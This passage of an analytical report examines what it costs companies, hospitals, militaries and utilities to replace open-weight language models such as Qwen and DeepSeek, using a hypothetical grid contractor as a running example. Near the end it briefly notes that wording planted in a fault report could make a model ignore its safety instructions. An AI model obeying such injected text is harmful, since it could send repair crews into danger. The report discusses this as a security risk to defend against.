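If Marlow splits the documents into 6 million passages and stores 1,024 four-byte numbers for each, the new embeddings take up about 25 gigabytes. Marlow would want to keep the old embeddings until the new search works. A store a hundred times larger would cost $69,000, which is still modest for a company with 200 million documents.

Adjusting whatever depends on the numbers in the embeddings costs more. If Marlow has set a threshold for how similar two faults must be before the system links them, it would have to find a new one. A second program trained on the old embeddings would also need retraining, as in the restaurant-menu example that might explain DoorDash's six-month estimate.

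An adopter might avoid recomputing by translating the old embeddings. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduces vec2vec, which learns to convert one model's embeddings into another's without needing examples of the same text embedded by both models. For one pair of embedding models, the correct match was the closest one 99% of the time after translation. Without translation, the correct match was almost never the closest and ranked about 4,169th on average.

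The translated embeddings were close to the real ones but not identical. Their cosine similarity was 0.80, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, so search results might get somewhat worse. An adopter that still has its documents can get exact embeddings for only $690, so translation is mainly useful to one that has deleted or lost the originals.

### Serving software and compressed versions

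Open weights need software that loads them and handles requests, which adopters of a hosted model never see. The common serving programs support many model families, so Marlow could often keep its program and load a new file. But it may have to wait for support if the new model has an unusual design. When Chen and colleagues trained adapters on phones, for instance, they had to handle the less common attention step in Qwen3.5 separately. Their software ran most of the model's matrix arithmetic on the phone's AI processor but ran part of that step on the ordinary processor.

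Many adopters also compress a model so that it fits on cheaper hardware. A model with 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compression program rounds groups of weights and stores a scaling factor for each group. Those factors are specific to the old model's weights, so Marlow can reuse the program but has to run it again on the new model.

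Developers sometimes release compressed versions of their models themselves. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of prompts for creative writing, used official 4-bit versions of two Qwen3 models. If such a version exists, Marlow only has to download it. Otherwise Marlow needs some computing time to compress the model and has to run its tests again, because rounding can change a model's answers. The move becomes expensive if the new model doesn't fit on the old processors even after compression. Marlow would then have to buy or rent more hardware, which could easily cost more than every retraining run in this section.

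### Test suites and whole systems

The test questions transfer best of all the parts, but Marlow would have to grade the new model's answers and, in regulated settings, might have to repeat an approval.

Verint's experience shows that an adopter can reuse some of its grading work. Anthropic was about to retire Claude 3 Haiku, the model behind Verint's question-answering service, which handles 5.3 million conversations a month in six regions. Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand, and the team used their judgments to measure the errors of an automated grader. On Verint's own questions, the grader accepted about 90% of correct answers but also about 38% of wrong ones. The team could then correct for those rates when it compared models. Casey and colleagues say that a test set needs this manual work only once.

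Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for customers who need file processing. With Qwen, the estimated share of correct answers rose by 9.8 points on Verint's own questions and by 6.4 points on a public test. Rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, whether manually or automatically, did not clearly improve on the original.

This is good evidence for Turtel's view, from a large system in daily use. But it is limited because Claude 3 Haiku was an old, small model that almost any serious candidate could improve on. A company replacing this year's best model with a rival would not have that advantage. Verint also had no fine-tuned weights to replace.

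Verint moved from an American hosted model to Qwen, a Chinese open-weight one, partly because Qwen was cheap and available in every region Verint served. Low switching costs can therefore also help Chinese models win customers.

Tursio, which sells search software to businesses, had more difficulty. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company moved its application from GPT-4-32k to GPT-4.1 over successive versions, analysed the failures along the way and built a testbed for the next move. Many adopters have no such testbed. In Kim's sample, only 4.5% of the messages developers wrote to describe their changes mentioned an evaluation or test suite.

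### Training data and coding agents

An adopter that has kept its training examples can fine-tune again on any new base model. Chen and colleagues measured how much this helped in the film-tagging experiment, across three upgrades that made the old adapters unusable. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
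| Old model with personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model with generic adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| New model, retrained on films and tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| New model, trained to imitate the old one | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |

Losing the customisation lowered performance by 12 to 15 points, and retraining on the original examples restored all of it. Xia and colleagues warn that adopters often no longer have those examples. Some may have deleted them for good reason, because privacy rules discourage companies from keeping a record of each user's choices.

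The last row shows a way around this. The researchers kept the film descriptions but not the tags. They ran the old model on the descriptions, recorded the probability it gave each tag, and trained a new adapter to reproduce those probabilities. This worked nearly as well as retraining with the tags. With only 32 descriptions per user, accuracy stayed level in the first upgrade and fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points in the others.

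Training a new model to imitate the old one requires a working copy of the old model. An adopter of open weights has a copy for as long as it keeps the files, but a user of a hosted model loses access when the provider retires it. In this respect, open weights make it easier to move to another model.

These experiments used small models and simple tasks, so they are a poor guide to what it takes to move a product like Composer 2. Marlow has several thousand reports and one adapter, which makes its case much closer to that of the film taggers. It should save the dispatchers' corrections in a form that doesn't depend on any particular model.

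Coding agents, AI systems that edit and run software, could reduce the remaining labour. Developers routinely use them for migration. In Kim's sample, 43% of the changes matched to a retired model carried a label naming an AI coding assistant as co-author. The label doesn't show how much of the work the assistant did. Kim also gives no comparable figure for other kinds of change, so it is unclear whether developers rely on agents more for migration than for other work.

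Agents are best suited to the changes Kim counted, such as renaming a model, changing a rejected setting or rewriting the code around a tool call. Amazon's drop from 60 person-days to two suggests that automation can also do much of the prompt work if there are labelled examples to score each attempt. Marlow could give an agent its old reports, its test questions and a new base model, and perhaps have a candidate system within days. Without the test questions, neither Marlow nor the agent could check whether the new system still sent crews to the right substation.

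## How much is built on Alibaba's Qwen

Developers build on Alibaba's Qwen more often than on any other open-weight family. Airbnb runs its support desk on Qwen, and Verint moved its question-answering service to it. Researchers have measured Qwen's spread better than that of its rivals, but the figures still vary widely. Estimates of the number of models derived from Qwen range from about 100,000 to more than 300,000. China's share of downloads is 17% in one study and 44% in a news report about the same study.

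### Counting derived models

Most of these figures come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. A developer who uploads a derived model can name its parent in a field called "base_model". If Marlow published its fault-report adapter and entered Qwen3-4B there, counts based on that field would include the adapter as a Qwen derivative. They would miss it if Marlow left the field blank.

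In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". A tag is weaker evidence of derivation, since it may mean only that a model shares Qwen's design. By August the count of derived models had reached 151,448, 4.7 times the count for Meta's Llama family, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, repeats that total but gives 151,448 for Hugging Face alone, so Alibaba's total presumably includes other sites, such as its own ModelScope.

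The word "derivative" also covers very different amounts of work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, lists fine-tuned models, adapters, merges, compressed copies and fine-tunes of already fine-tuned models. A hobbyist who compresses one Qwen model to five sizes can add five derivatives in an evening. Most repositories of any kind have few users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads in Hugging Face's August data.

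*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading language models, uses a stricter count. It excludes copies repackaged to run on personal computers and any derivative with five or fewer downloads. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

The 69% figure is a share of the models added in February, which can differ a lot from a share of the total. Suppose a site holds 100,000 derived models and 20% of them come from one family. If that family supplies 69% of the next 10,000, its share of the total rises only to about 24%. Alibaba also released Qwen3.5 in February, and Lambert and Brand put Qwen's base level since May 2025 at 40% or more, so 69% may overstate its usual lead.

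No count includes models that their makers keep private. One example is Cursor's Composer 2, whose customers did not know it was built on a Chinese model. Marlow would probably keep its model private too, as would most companies that fine-tune on their customers' data. The counts therefore cover only the derivatives that developers choose to publish, and nobody knows how well these represent commercial use.

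### Downloads

Downloads are an even rougher guide. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so automated software tests that fetch a small model many times a day inflate its total. A company that copies a model to its own servers once and serves millions of customers with it may add only one download.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to exclude automated downloads. Using Hugging Face's internal logs, they counted at most one download of a model per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers for 15.8%.

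These shares look low because 57.6% of the downloads were of models uploaded by individuals and online groups that the study assigns to no country. Many of these uploaders repackage other developers' models. A download of a volunteer's compressed copy of Qwen counts toward the volunteer's total, not China's. China had about 40% of the downloads that the study does assign to a country.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* cites the same study for a Chinese share of 44.2%, or 2.7 billion downloads. But the study analysed only 2.2 billion downloads from all countries. The higher figure probably comes from the study's public dashboard, whose data still contains duplicates. The House committees' figure of 41% matches one that Hugging Face published in March 2026 for the previous year. Hugging Face did not explain how it treated repeated downloads or repackaged copies.

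Download estimates for Qwen alone vary just as much. On 15 August 2026, Fortune reported more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Six days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Qwen had passed one billion in total. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million on Hugging Face by March, about 82% of downloads of all the Chinese language models they tracked.

Qwen's lead also depends on model size. It had 44% of downloads among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but DeepSeek led among those above 250 billion, with 47%. Between 100 and 250 billion, the most downloaded model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Marlow would therefore be much more likely to end up with Qwen if it wanted a small model for a single machine than a large one for a data centre.

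Longpre and colleagues also found that adopters increasingly download models they could not rebuild. Among 2,875 of the most downloaded models, the share of downloads going to those with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Chinese releases cannot explain the whole decline, because the share had already fallen to 58.5% in 2023, well before Qwen and DeepSeek became so popular.

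### Scientific papers

Scientists usually name the models they use, so their papers are better evidence of use than download counts. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for model names. Classifiers then removed false matches, such as llamas the animal, and mentions of models that the researchers hadn't used. The classifier that separated use from mere mention was 89% accurate in testing, so some errors remain.

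The most useful papers for this purpose are those that relied on a single model family, because their authors had to choose one. (A paper that compares ten models may include Qwen simply because readers expect it.) There were 16,125 single-family papers in the first half of 2026, of which 7,097, or 44.0%, used an open-weight family. About 61% of those open-weight choices were Chinese, and 83% of the Chinese ones were Qwen. Qwen's share of open-weight choices was therefore

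0.61 × 0.83 ≈ 0.51

The number of papers, 3,544 out of 7,097, gives 49.9%, and the difference is due to rounding. Among all papers that used a single model family, open or closed, Qwen's share was 22.0%, half that of OpenAI's GPT family.

Much of Qwen's lead comes from researchers in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that a 2026 paper from a Chinese institution had a 37.1% chance of using a Chinese open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the chance was 9.2%, and they were twice as likely to use an open-weight model from elsewhere. These estimates are uncertain because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. Still, they suggest that scientists outside China depend on Qwen much less than the 50% figure implies.

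Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found almost no references to Qwen or DeepSeek in US patent documents, although researchers at American companies refer to both in papers. They suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models in patents for legal and political reasons. Delay may also contribute, since patent applications usually become public about 18 months after filing. Either way, patents are a poor measure of how many American products contain Qwen.

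### The claim of 30% of global workloads

*China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that Chinese models grew from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. An ARY News headline, *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, gives a similar figure. Both match a study of the OpenRouter marketplace.

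*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their average over the year to November 2025 was 13.0%, slightly less than the 13.7% for open models from the rest of the world. Most of the growth came in the second half of 2025, so the average understates their share by the end of the year. The 30% figure was a peak, although it is popularly presented as their usual share.

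Calling the traffic "global" is a bigger mistake, because a share of OpenRouter's traffic can't be reliably converted into a share of the world's. OpenRouter doesn't handle conversations in the ChatGPT app or requests from companies that buy directly from a developer, and including those would probably lower the Chinese share. It also doesn't cover models that companies run themselves, such as Airbnb's Qwen, and including those would raise the Chinese share.

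Later figures from OpenRouter are higher, but they cover different usage. Lambert and Brand's figure of 72.7% for the Chinese share in January 2026 excludes closed models, and eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* covers only American businesses. Token shares also exaggerate the commercial importance of cheap models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that open-weight models receive about 15% of spending on OpenRouter, roughly a third of their share of tokens.

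This traffic is weak evidence of how much is built on Qwen. Over the year that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's models processed 14.37 trillion tokens and Qwen's 5.59 trillion. Developers seem to prefer Qwen for building derived models and DeepSeek for requests to a hosted model. Building derived models matters more for lock-in because fine-tuned systems are harder to move.

### How Qwen overtook Llama

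Qwen is the third family in three years to lead in new derivatives. By Lambert and Brand's count, the French company Mistral had 57% of them in December 2023, and Meta had 44% in August 2024. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 the following month and began to take share from Meta's Llama. In April 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 and Meta released Llama 4, which met with little enthusiasm. Meta later changed course on open models. Qwen's cumulative downloads passed Llama's in September 2025, by 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had almost twice as many downloads as Llama.

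On OpenRouter, Llama fell even faster. Meta's share of open-model tokens was 37.4% in January 2025. By August it was recorded as zero because no Meta model was among the ten most used. A year later, Fortune put Llama's share of routed volume below 1%.

The same history shows how concentrated the field is and how quickly a leader can lose its place. In August 2024, concern about everyone building on one company's models would have centered on Meta. Qwen's lead might last longer than Meta's did. In early 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* judged that "dethroning Qwen in adoption in 2026 looks impossible overall", and through July developers were still adding roughly 200 Qwen derivatives a day. Alibaba also offers models in many more sizes than most of its rivals, so a competitor with one excellent model would threaten only part of its lead.

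### Popularity and lock-in

Llama's decline is good evidence that the market as a whole was not stuck with Llama. It is weaker evidence about individual adopters, because many new derivatives come from people starting a project, who have nothing to switch from. A company that fine-tuned Llama in 2024 may still be using that model. Meta kept about 10% of new derivatives even though it released few new models, perhaps partly because existing users preferred a family they already knew.

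The total number of derivatives is no better as a measure of lock-in, because it includes abandoned repositories. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Many of Qwen's 151,448 derivatives are probably experiments that nobody would pay to replace.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides the best evidence on switching. It tracks the model versions sold through OpenRouter and finds that a leading version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer versions from other developers take about four fifths of the lost share. If customers were tied to one model family, that family's next version should take most of the lost share.

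But a version's share can fall without customers leaving it. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year, and the median version still on sale after that year earned only 8% less than before. Existing work could have stayed on the old version while new work went to newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that versions also lose share within individual applications, which suggests that existing customers send at least their additional work elsewhere.

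The speed of change varies by task. A leading version's share halves in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but does not decline for translation. OpenRouter's customers also switch models unusually readily. Zhang and colleagues expect companies with tested and approved integrations to switch more slowly, and Marlow would be one such company.

The popularity figures don't show that switching costs keep anyone on Qwen. But concentration can cause trouble even if each adopter could leave easily. If researchers found a serious fault in a popular Qwen model, thousands of companies might need a replacement in the same week and would compete for the same engineers and processors.

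## Open-weight models in hospitals, armed forces and utilities

Hospitals, armed forces and utilities would struggle to replace a faulty model within a week, even with plenty of engineers and processors. Someone has to show that a new model is safe before staff can rely on it in a critical system, and often someone else has to agree.

### Why replacement takes longer in a critical system

Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical grid contractor, finds a better model for its fault reports. A bad work order could send a crew to a live line, so Marlow has to show that dangerous errors are rare. If the model makes such an error with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent test reports without one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Marlow can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* after an error-free run long enough that

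(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*

To rule out a dangerous-error rate above one in 1,000, Marlow needs the new model to handle about 3,000 reports without a dangerous error. An engineer would spend 250 hours checking its answers, at five minutes each. The old model's clean record doesn't count toward the 3,000, because the new model may fail on different reports.

Marlow then sends its results to the network operator that approved the old system. In medicine, a national regulator may be responsible for approval. Hiring more engineers can speed up the testing but not the review.

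Staff also have to learn the new model's mistakes. Marlow's dispatchers may know that the old model confuses two substations with similar names, and check for it. A replacement that makes fewer errors overall could still make some that the dispatchers don't know to check for.

Each of these steps is slower on an isolated network, which has no connection to the internet. Someone has to scan the new model's files, carry them in and confirm that they run on the existing processors. When engineers can't explain a failure, they can't simply send the logs to an outside specialist, because the logs may be confidential.

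Finally, the contract may name the model. If a supplier has promised to maintain one system for years, changing it might require a contract amendment or a new tender. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this with military hardware. The US Army once turned down an aircraft bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because it fell short on modular design, and chose a supplier that provided the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS argues that open weights would likewise let other firms compete to retune and maintain an AI system. That works best if the buyer also obtains the contractor's fine-tuned weights, which the contractor may regard as its own property.

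### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Hospitals in China provide the best-documented case of open-weight models in critical services. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of the country's top 100 hospitals by late June. The first dated from 10 February, and 37 were in place a month later.

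Chen and Miao (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* that 90 large hospitals were using DeepSeek. Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that at least 300 hospitals of all kinds were using it by early March 2025.

Jiang and colleagues relied on what hospitals announced on their websites and WeChat accounts. Of the 58 deployments, 35 were meant to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical documents, 28 with appointments and 23 with treatment or medication. Hospitals ran at least 37 of them privately and did not say how they ran the rest. Jiang and colleagues warn that a deployed model may not be in full use.

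Smaller hospitals mostly chose smaller models. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ten hospitals outside the top rank, all of which ran DeepSeek on their own premises. Eight used versions with 32 or 70 billion weights instead of the full 671 billion. DeepSeek made the 32-billion version from Qwen and the 70-billion version from Meta's Llama, so a hospital that says it uses DeepSeek may be running a derivative of an American model.

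Lv and colleagues estimate that the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year and the full model at least 2 million. These estimates are rough, because they are based on 160 gigabytes of graphics memory for the full model, which would need about 335 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. Two of the researchers also work for a health-software company that builds on DeepSeek.

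The hospitals published little evidence of testing. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before deployment, 13 gave results, and none explained how the hospital had tested the model. Jiang and colleagues found 27 studies of DeepSeek on clinical cases, but none examined a system that a hospital had deployed. The median test set in these studies had 21 cases. By the formula above, a model that made no errors in 21 cases could still be wrong 13% of the time. A later review by Zhang et al. (2026) also judged the evidence on DeepSeek in medicine to be mostly low-quality and based on simulations.

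Chinese regulation helps explain the speed of deployment. China has review criteria for medical-device software that uses deep learning to assist decisions, cited in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*. But Jiang and colleagues say that current policy mainly regulates the companies that supply AI and places few direct constraints on the hospitals that deploy it.

Many of these hospitals could therefore probably replace DeepSeek easily. A hospital that installed R1 within weeks of its release, with little testing, could install a successor the same way. Switching is easy partly because the hospital skipped work that would have protected patients. Stricter rules would make the next change safer but slower.

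Some leading hospitals have invested more. Sun Yat-sen University's First Affiliated Hospital helped build a specialised model for peritoneal dialysis, and Fudan University's Zhongshan Hospital launched one for cardiology. Both hospitals would have to repeat some training and testing if they changed the base model. Peking University First Hospital uses Alibaba's Qwen-Plus alongside DeepSeek, so it has some experience with an alternative.

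### Changing the model inside a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. This may include software that recommends a treatment, but generally not software that only books appointments. A manufacturer usually needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

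A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain permission for some changes in advance. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan, which is optional, has three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for making and testing it, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

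In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials described a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Its approved plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to run faster if its accuracy stays above a fixed level. Retraining makes it 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the update without asking the FDA again. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, which requires a new submission because the plan doesn't cover it.

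Replacing the base model looks more like the change of dose, unless the manufacturer planned for it. In the earlier version of the guidance, FDA (2024) suggested plans for changes such as retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, or supporting an updated operating system. It also recommended that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might be able to name one alternative model, describe how it would adapt that model and set the pass marks, but it could hardly do this for an unreleased model.

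Without such a plan, the manufacturer would have to adapt the new model, test the whole device, submit the results and wait for clearance. The wait may take less time than the earlier steps. UpDoc, which makes diabetes software that uses a language model, filed its submission on 29 September 2025 and received clearance 85 days later, on 23 December, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. The 85 days don't include the work that went into the submission. This was a first clearance rather than a change of model, so it is only a rough guide.

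The FDA is still deciding how to treat devices built on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies adapt. It took comments on a discussion paper until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The options for handling changes to such a model range from keeping internal records to obtaining authorisation first (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The agency doubts that older testing methods will work, because a language model may have too many possible inputs and outputs to sample properly (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

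Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes one idea in the FDA's paper, which is to test a modified device against the same capabilities as the original. A manufacturer could then reuse its test suite and thresholds for each new model, which could make replacement cheaper.

Another idea is for developers to voluntarily file information about a foundation model with the FDA, which device manufacturers could then refer to. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished device. The idea may help users of open weights less, because a developer that gives its model away and has no contract with the manufacturer has little reason to file anything.

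One clear advantage of open weights is that a device maker with its own copy of the model decides when it changes. The provider of a hosted model can update or retire it, and the device maker then has to find out whether the device is still safe. There is little experience with either arrangement so far. By 1 May 2026, only two public summaries of 510(k) clearances, a common type of FDA clearance, mentioned a foundation model, and both were for products from the company Aidoc (Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026)).

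### What Chinese military buyers asked for

The House committees that investigated Airbnb and DoorDash also examined Chinese military procurement records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of those records.

| Date | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Military office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen and DeepSeek |
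| May 2026 | Developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | Cyber training facility | DeepSeek |

The training facility is a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The notice required DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". If a contractor designs the range around DeepSeek alone, switching to another model later could be expensive. Switching would be easier in the May project, since its software would have to work with four model families from the start. The medical notice also allows a choice between two model families.

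These records show what the military wanted to buy, but not that a contractor delivered it. The committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek. Evidence from military hospitals is stronger. Lv and colleagues list the PLA General Hospital, which runs R1 on site with Huawei's Ascend processors, and the Army Medical University's Xinqiao Hospital, which uses two smaller versions for case analysis and office work.

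China's armed forces do not depend on a foreign developer for any of these models. They still wanted local copies, probably for secrecy as much as for security of supply.

### The Palantir and Nvidia offer

American agencies can now buy something similar. In June 2026 the data-analysis company Palantir launched an "intelligent engine" built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, the engine can run on isolated networks, and government agencies and infrastructure operators can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

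Intelligence Community News' *Palantir unveils engine for deploying NVIDIA Nemotron* describes an engine that records how staff use it and trains the model further on those records. An agency that uses the engine for three years would own a model well adapted to its work. The adjustments would fit only Nemotron, so a sensible agency would secure the right to export the usage records in case it wants to retrain another model.

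Even if the agency owned the weights, it would still depend on Palantir, whose software connects the model to the agency's data and controls who may see what. The whole system also runs on Nvidia's processors. If the agency left Palantir, it would keep a working model but would have to rebuild the connections to its data. It would still be better off than if it had no copy of the weights.

An agency could also use the same models through a cloud service, without holding the weights itself. AWS's *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock* announces that Amazon's government cloud offers Nemotron and OpenAI's open-weight models. If Amazon withdrew the service, the agency could download the public weights, but it would need another approved place to run them.

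Nvidia is describing its own new product, so its account is weak evidence of how well the arrangement works in practice. The account also doesn't show how much quality an agency loses by using Nemotron. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, says the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. US civilian agencies have had fewer of these models to choose from since October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from their IT systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

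### Advice and control in utilities

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said many of the company's US customers already use Nemotron models, including organisations that support critical infrastructure, according to ExecutiveBiz. Karp named none of them and did not say what they use the models for. His statement is much weaker evidence than the Chinese hospitals' announcements, which identify the institution and the intended use. He could be referring to a power company that uses a model to search old manuals or to one that lets a model operate equipment, and the two would face very different risks.

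At a utility, document search and fault diagnosis are advisory uses. The model finds a page in a manual or suggests why a transformer overheated, and an engineer can check the answer. If the utility has to remove the model, repairs take longer but the electricity stays on. The utility could also test a replacement on past faults before anyone relies on it.

Direct control means the model's output operates equipment without a person's approval, for instance by opening a circuit breaker. The utility would have to validate the model, the software that turns its output into commands, and the fallback for when the model gives no answer. Changing the model could mean repeating all of these tests.

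Models are too slow for some of these uses. Protective relays on a power line typically have to react within a fraction of a second, while one Chinese hospital reported that its private DeepSeek answered in under three seconds. A telecoms operator might more plausibly let a model reroute traffic, where a delay of a few seconds can be acceptable.

Marlow's dispatchers approve each work order the model drafts, so its output is formally advisory. But a dispatcher who approves 200 drafts in a shift may stop reading them closely, and the model would then be making decisions when Marlow had tested it only for giving advice. A utility can gauge its dependence on a model by checking how often staff reject its advice and whether they could still do the work without it.

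### The cost of keeping a model that nobody can switch off

Many operators of critical systems want isolated copies of open-weight models because no supplier can switch them off. James Marks, a retired US major general, argues in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that the provider of a closed model can change its policies or restrict access overnight, and that no commander would accept such a single point of failure in a weapon system. CSIS adds that an agency running open weights on its own machines might not need to certify an outside model developer. Privacy also matters to hospitals. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (2025), by Chang, Xu and Wei of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, lists privacy among the main obstacles to using language models in medicine.

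They are right about supply, but a hospital that runs R1 on its own servers will have to pay to keep the system useful and safe. The stricter its approval process, the more each improvement costs.

Suppose that Marlow's model falls behind newer ones at a steady rate, so that after *t* years the old model costs Marlow *dt* euros a year in lost savings. Each replacement costs *S*. If Marlow replaces the model every *n* years, its average annual cost is

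*S*/*n* + *dn*/2

which is lowest when *n* = √(2*S*/*d*). With a switching cost of €160,000 and *d* at €80,000, Marlow should replace the model every two years. If validation and approval raise the switching cost to €640,000, the best interval is four years and the average annual cost doubles from €160,000 to €320,000. An operator with strict safety rules may therefore be right to run an older model than its competitors do.

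Some problems with an ageing model are easy to fix. A hospital can connect the model to a store of current treatment guidelines and update those documents without changing the weights. It would still want to check that the model follows a new guideline when it was trained on the old one.

Security fixes are harder to schedule. If researchers find a flaw in the program that runs the model, its developers can publish a patch, and Marlow can carry it onto the isolated network and repeat some tests. A flaw in the weights can't be patched as simply. For example, certain wording in a fault report might make the model ignore its safety instructions. Isolation keeps most attackers away from the machine but doesn't stop a harmful report from reaching the model through the normal queue. Marlow could block the wording, though an attacker might find other wording that works. If Marlow fine-tunes the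 model or installs a successor, it has to validate the result.

Marlow could pay for help with such fixes. Nvidia, for example, sells a software suite that supports Nemotron deployments. Marlow would then depend on a supplier again, though the supplier could withdraw only its help and not the model.

Marlow could also validate a second model while the first is in service. The testing would take another 250 hours, and the operator would have to approve both models. Marlow would then have an approved replacement if someone found a serious flaw in the first model or a government banned it. The second model should come from a different developer and a different base, since two derivatives of Qwen might share a flaw and fall under the same ban.

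## National models in Singapore and South Korea

Many governments are paying for their own language models, partly to rely less on American and Chinese companies. More than half of the projects that explain their method start from another developer's open weights.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. In January 2026 it covered 50 projects, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an analysis by one of the index's authors. Of the 40 teams that had disclosed how they built their models, 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both.

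The 23 projects with a base used 36 base models in total, because several used more than one. Meta's Llama accounted for 14 of the 36, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. Consensus Drift counts one Qwen project before 2025, Singapore's SEA-LION, but SEA-LION launched in late 2023 and adopted Qwen only in November 2025. Qwen's rise was therefore more sudden than that count suggests. By mid-2026, national projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates were using Qwen, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

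By then the index contained about 63 model projects, and teams had trained about 40% of them from scratch. CNAS attributes the growth of from-scratch projects to governments' fear that foreign providers will cut them off. Most governments have a looser definition of sovereignty, which CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* describes as being able to run, modify and govern a model at home without depending on a foreign firm's API or licence terms. A downloaded copy of Qwen under a permissive licence would be enough. Singapore has mostly used this definition, while South Korea wrote a much stricter one into the rules of a contest.

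### SEA-LION's changes of base

AI Singapore, a national research programme, publishes SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) with funding from Singapore's National Research Foundation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists SEA-LION as an example of a country building its own model. That description fits the first versions, small models that AI Singapore trained from scratch, better than the later ones, which it made by further training other developers' models.

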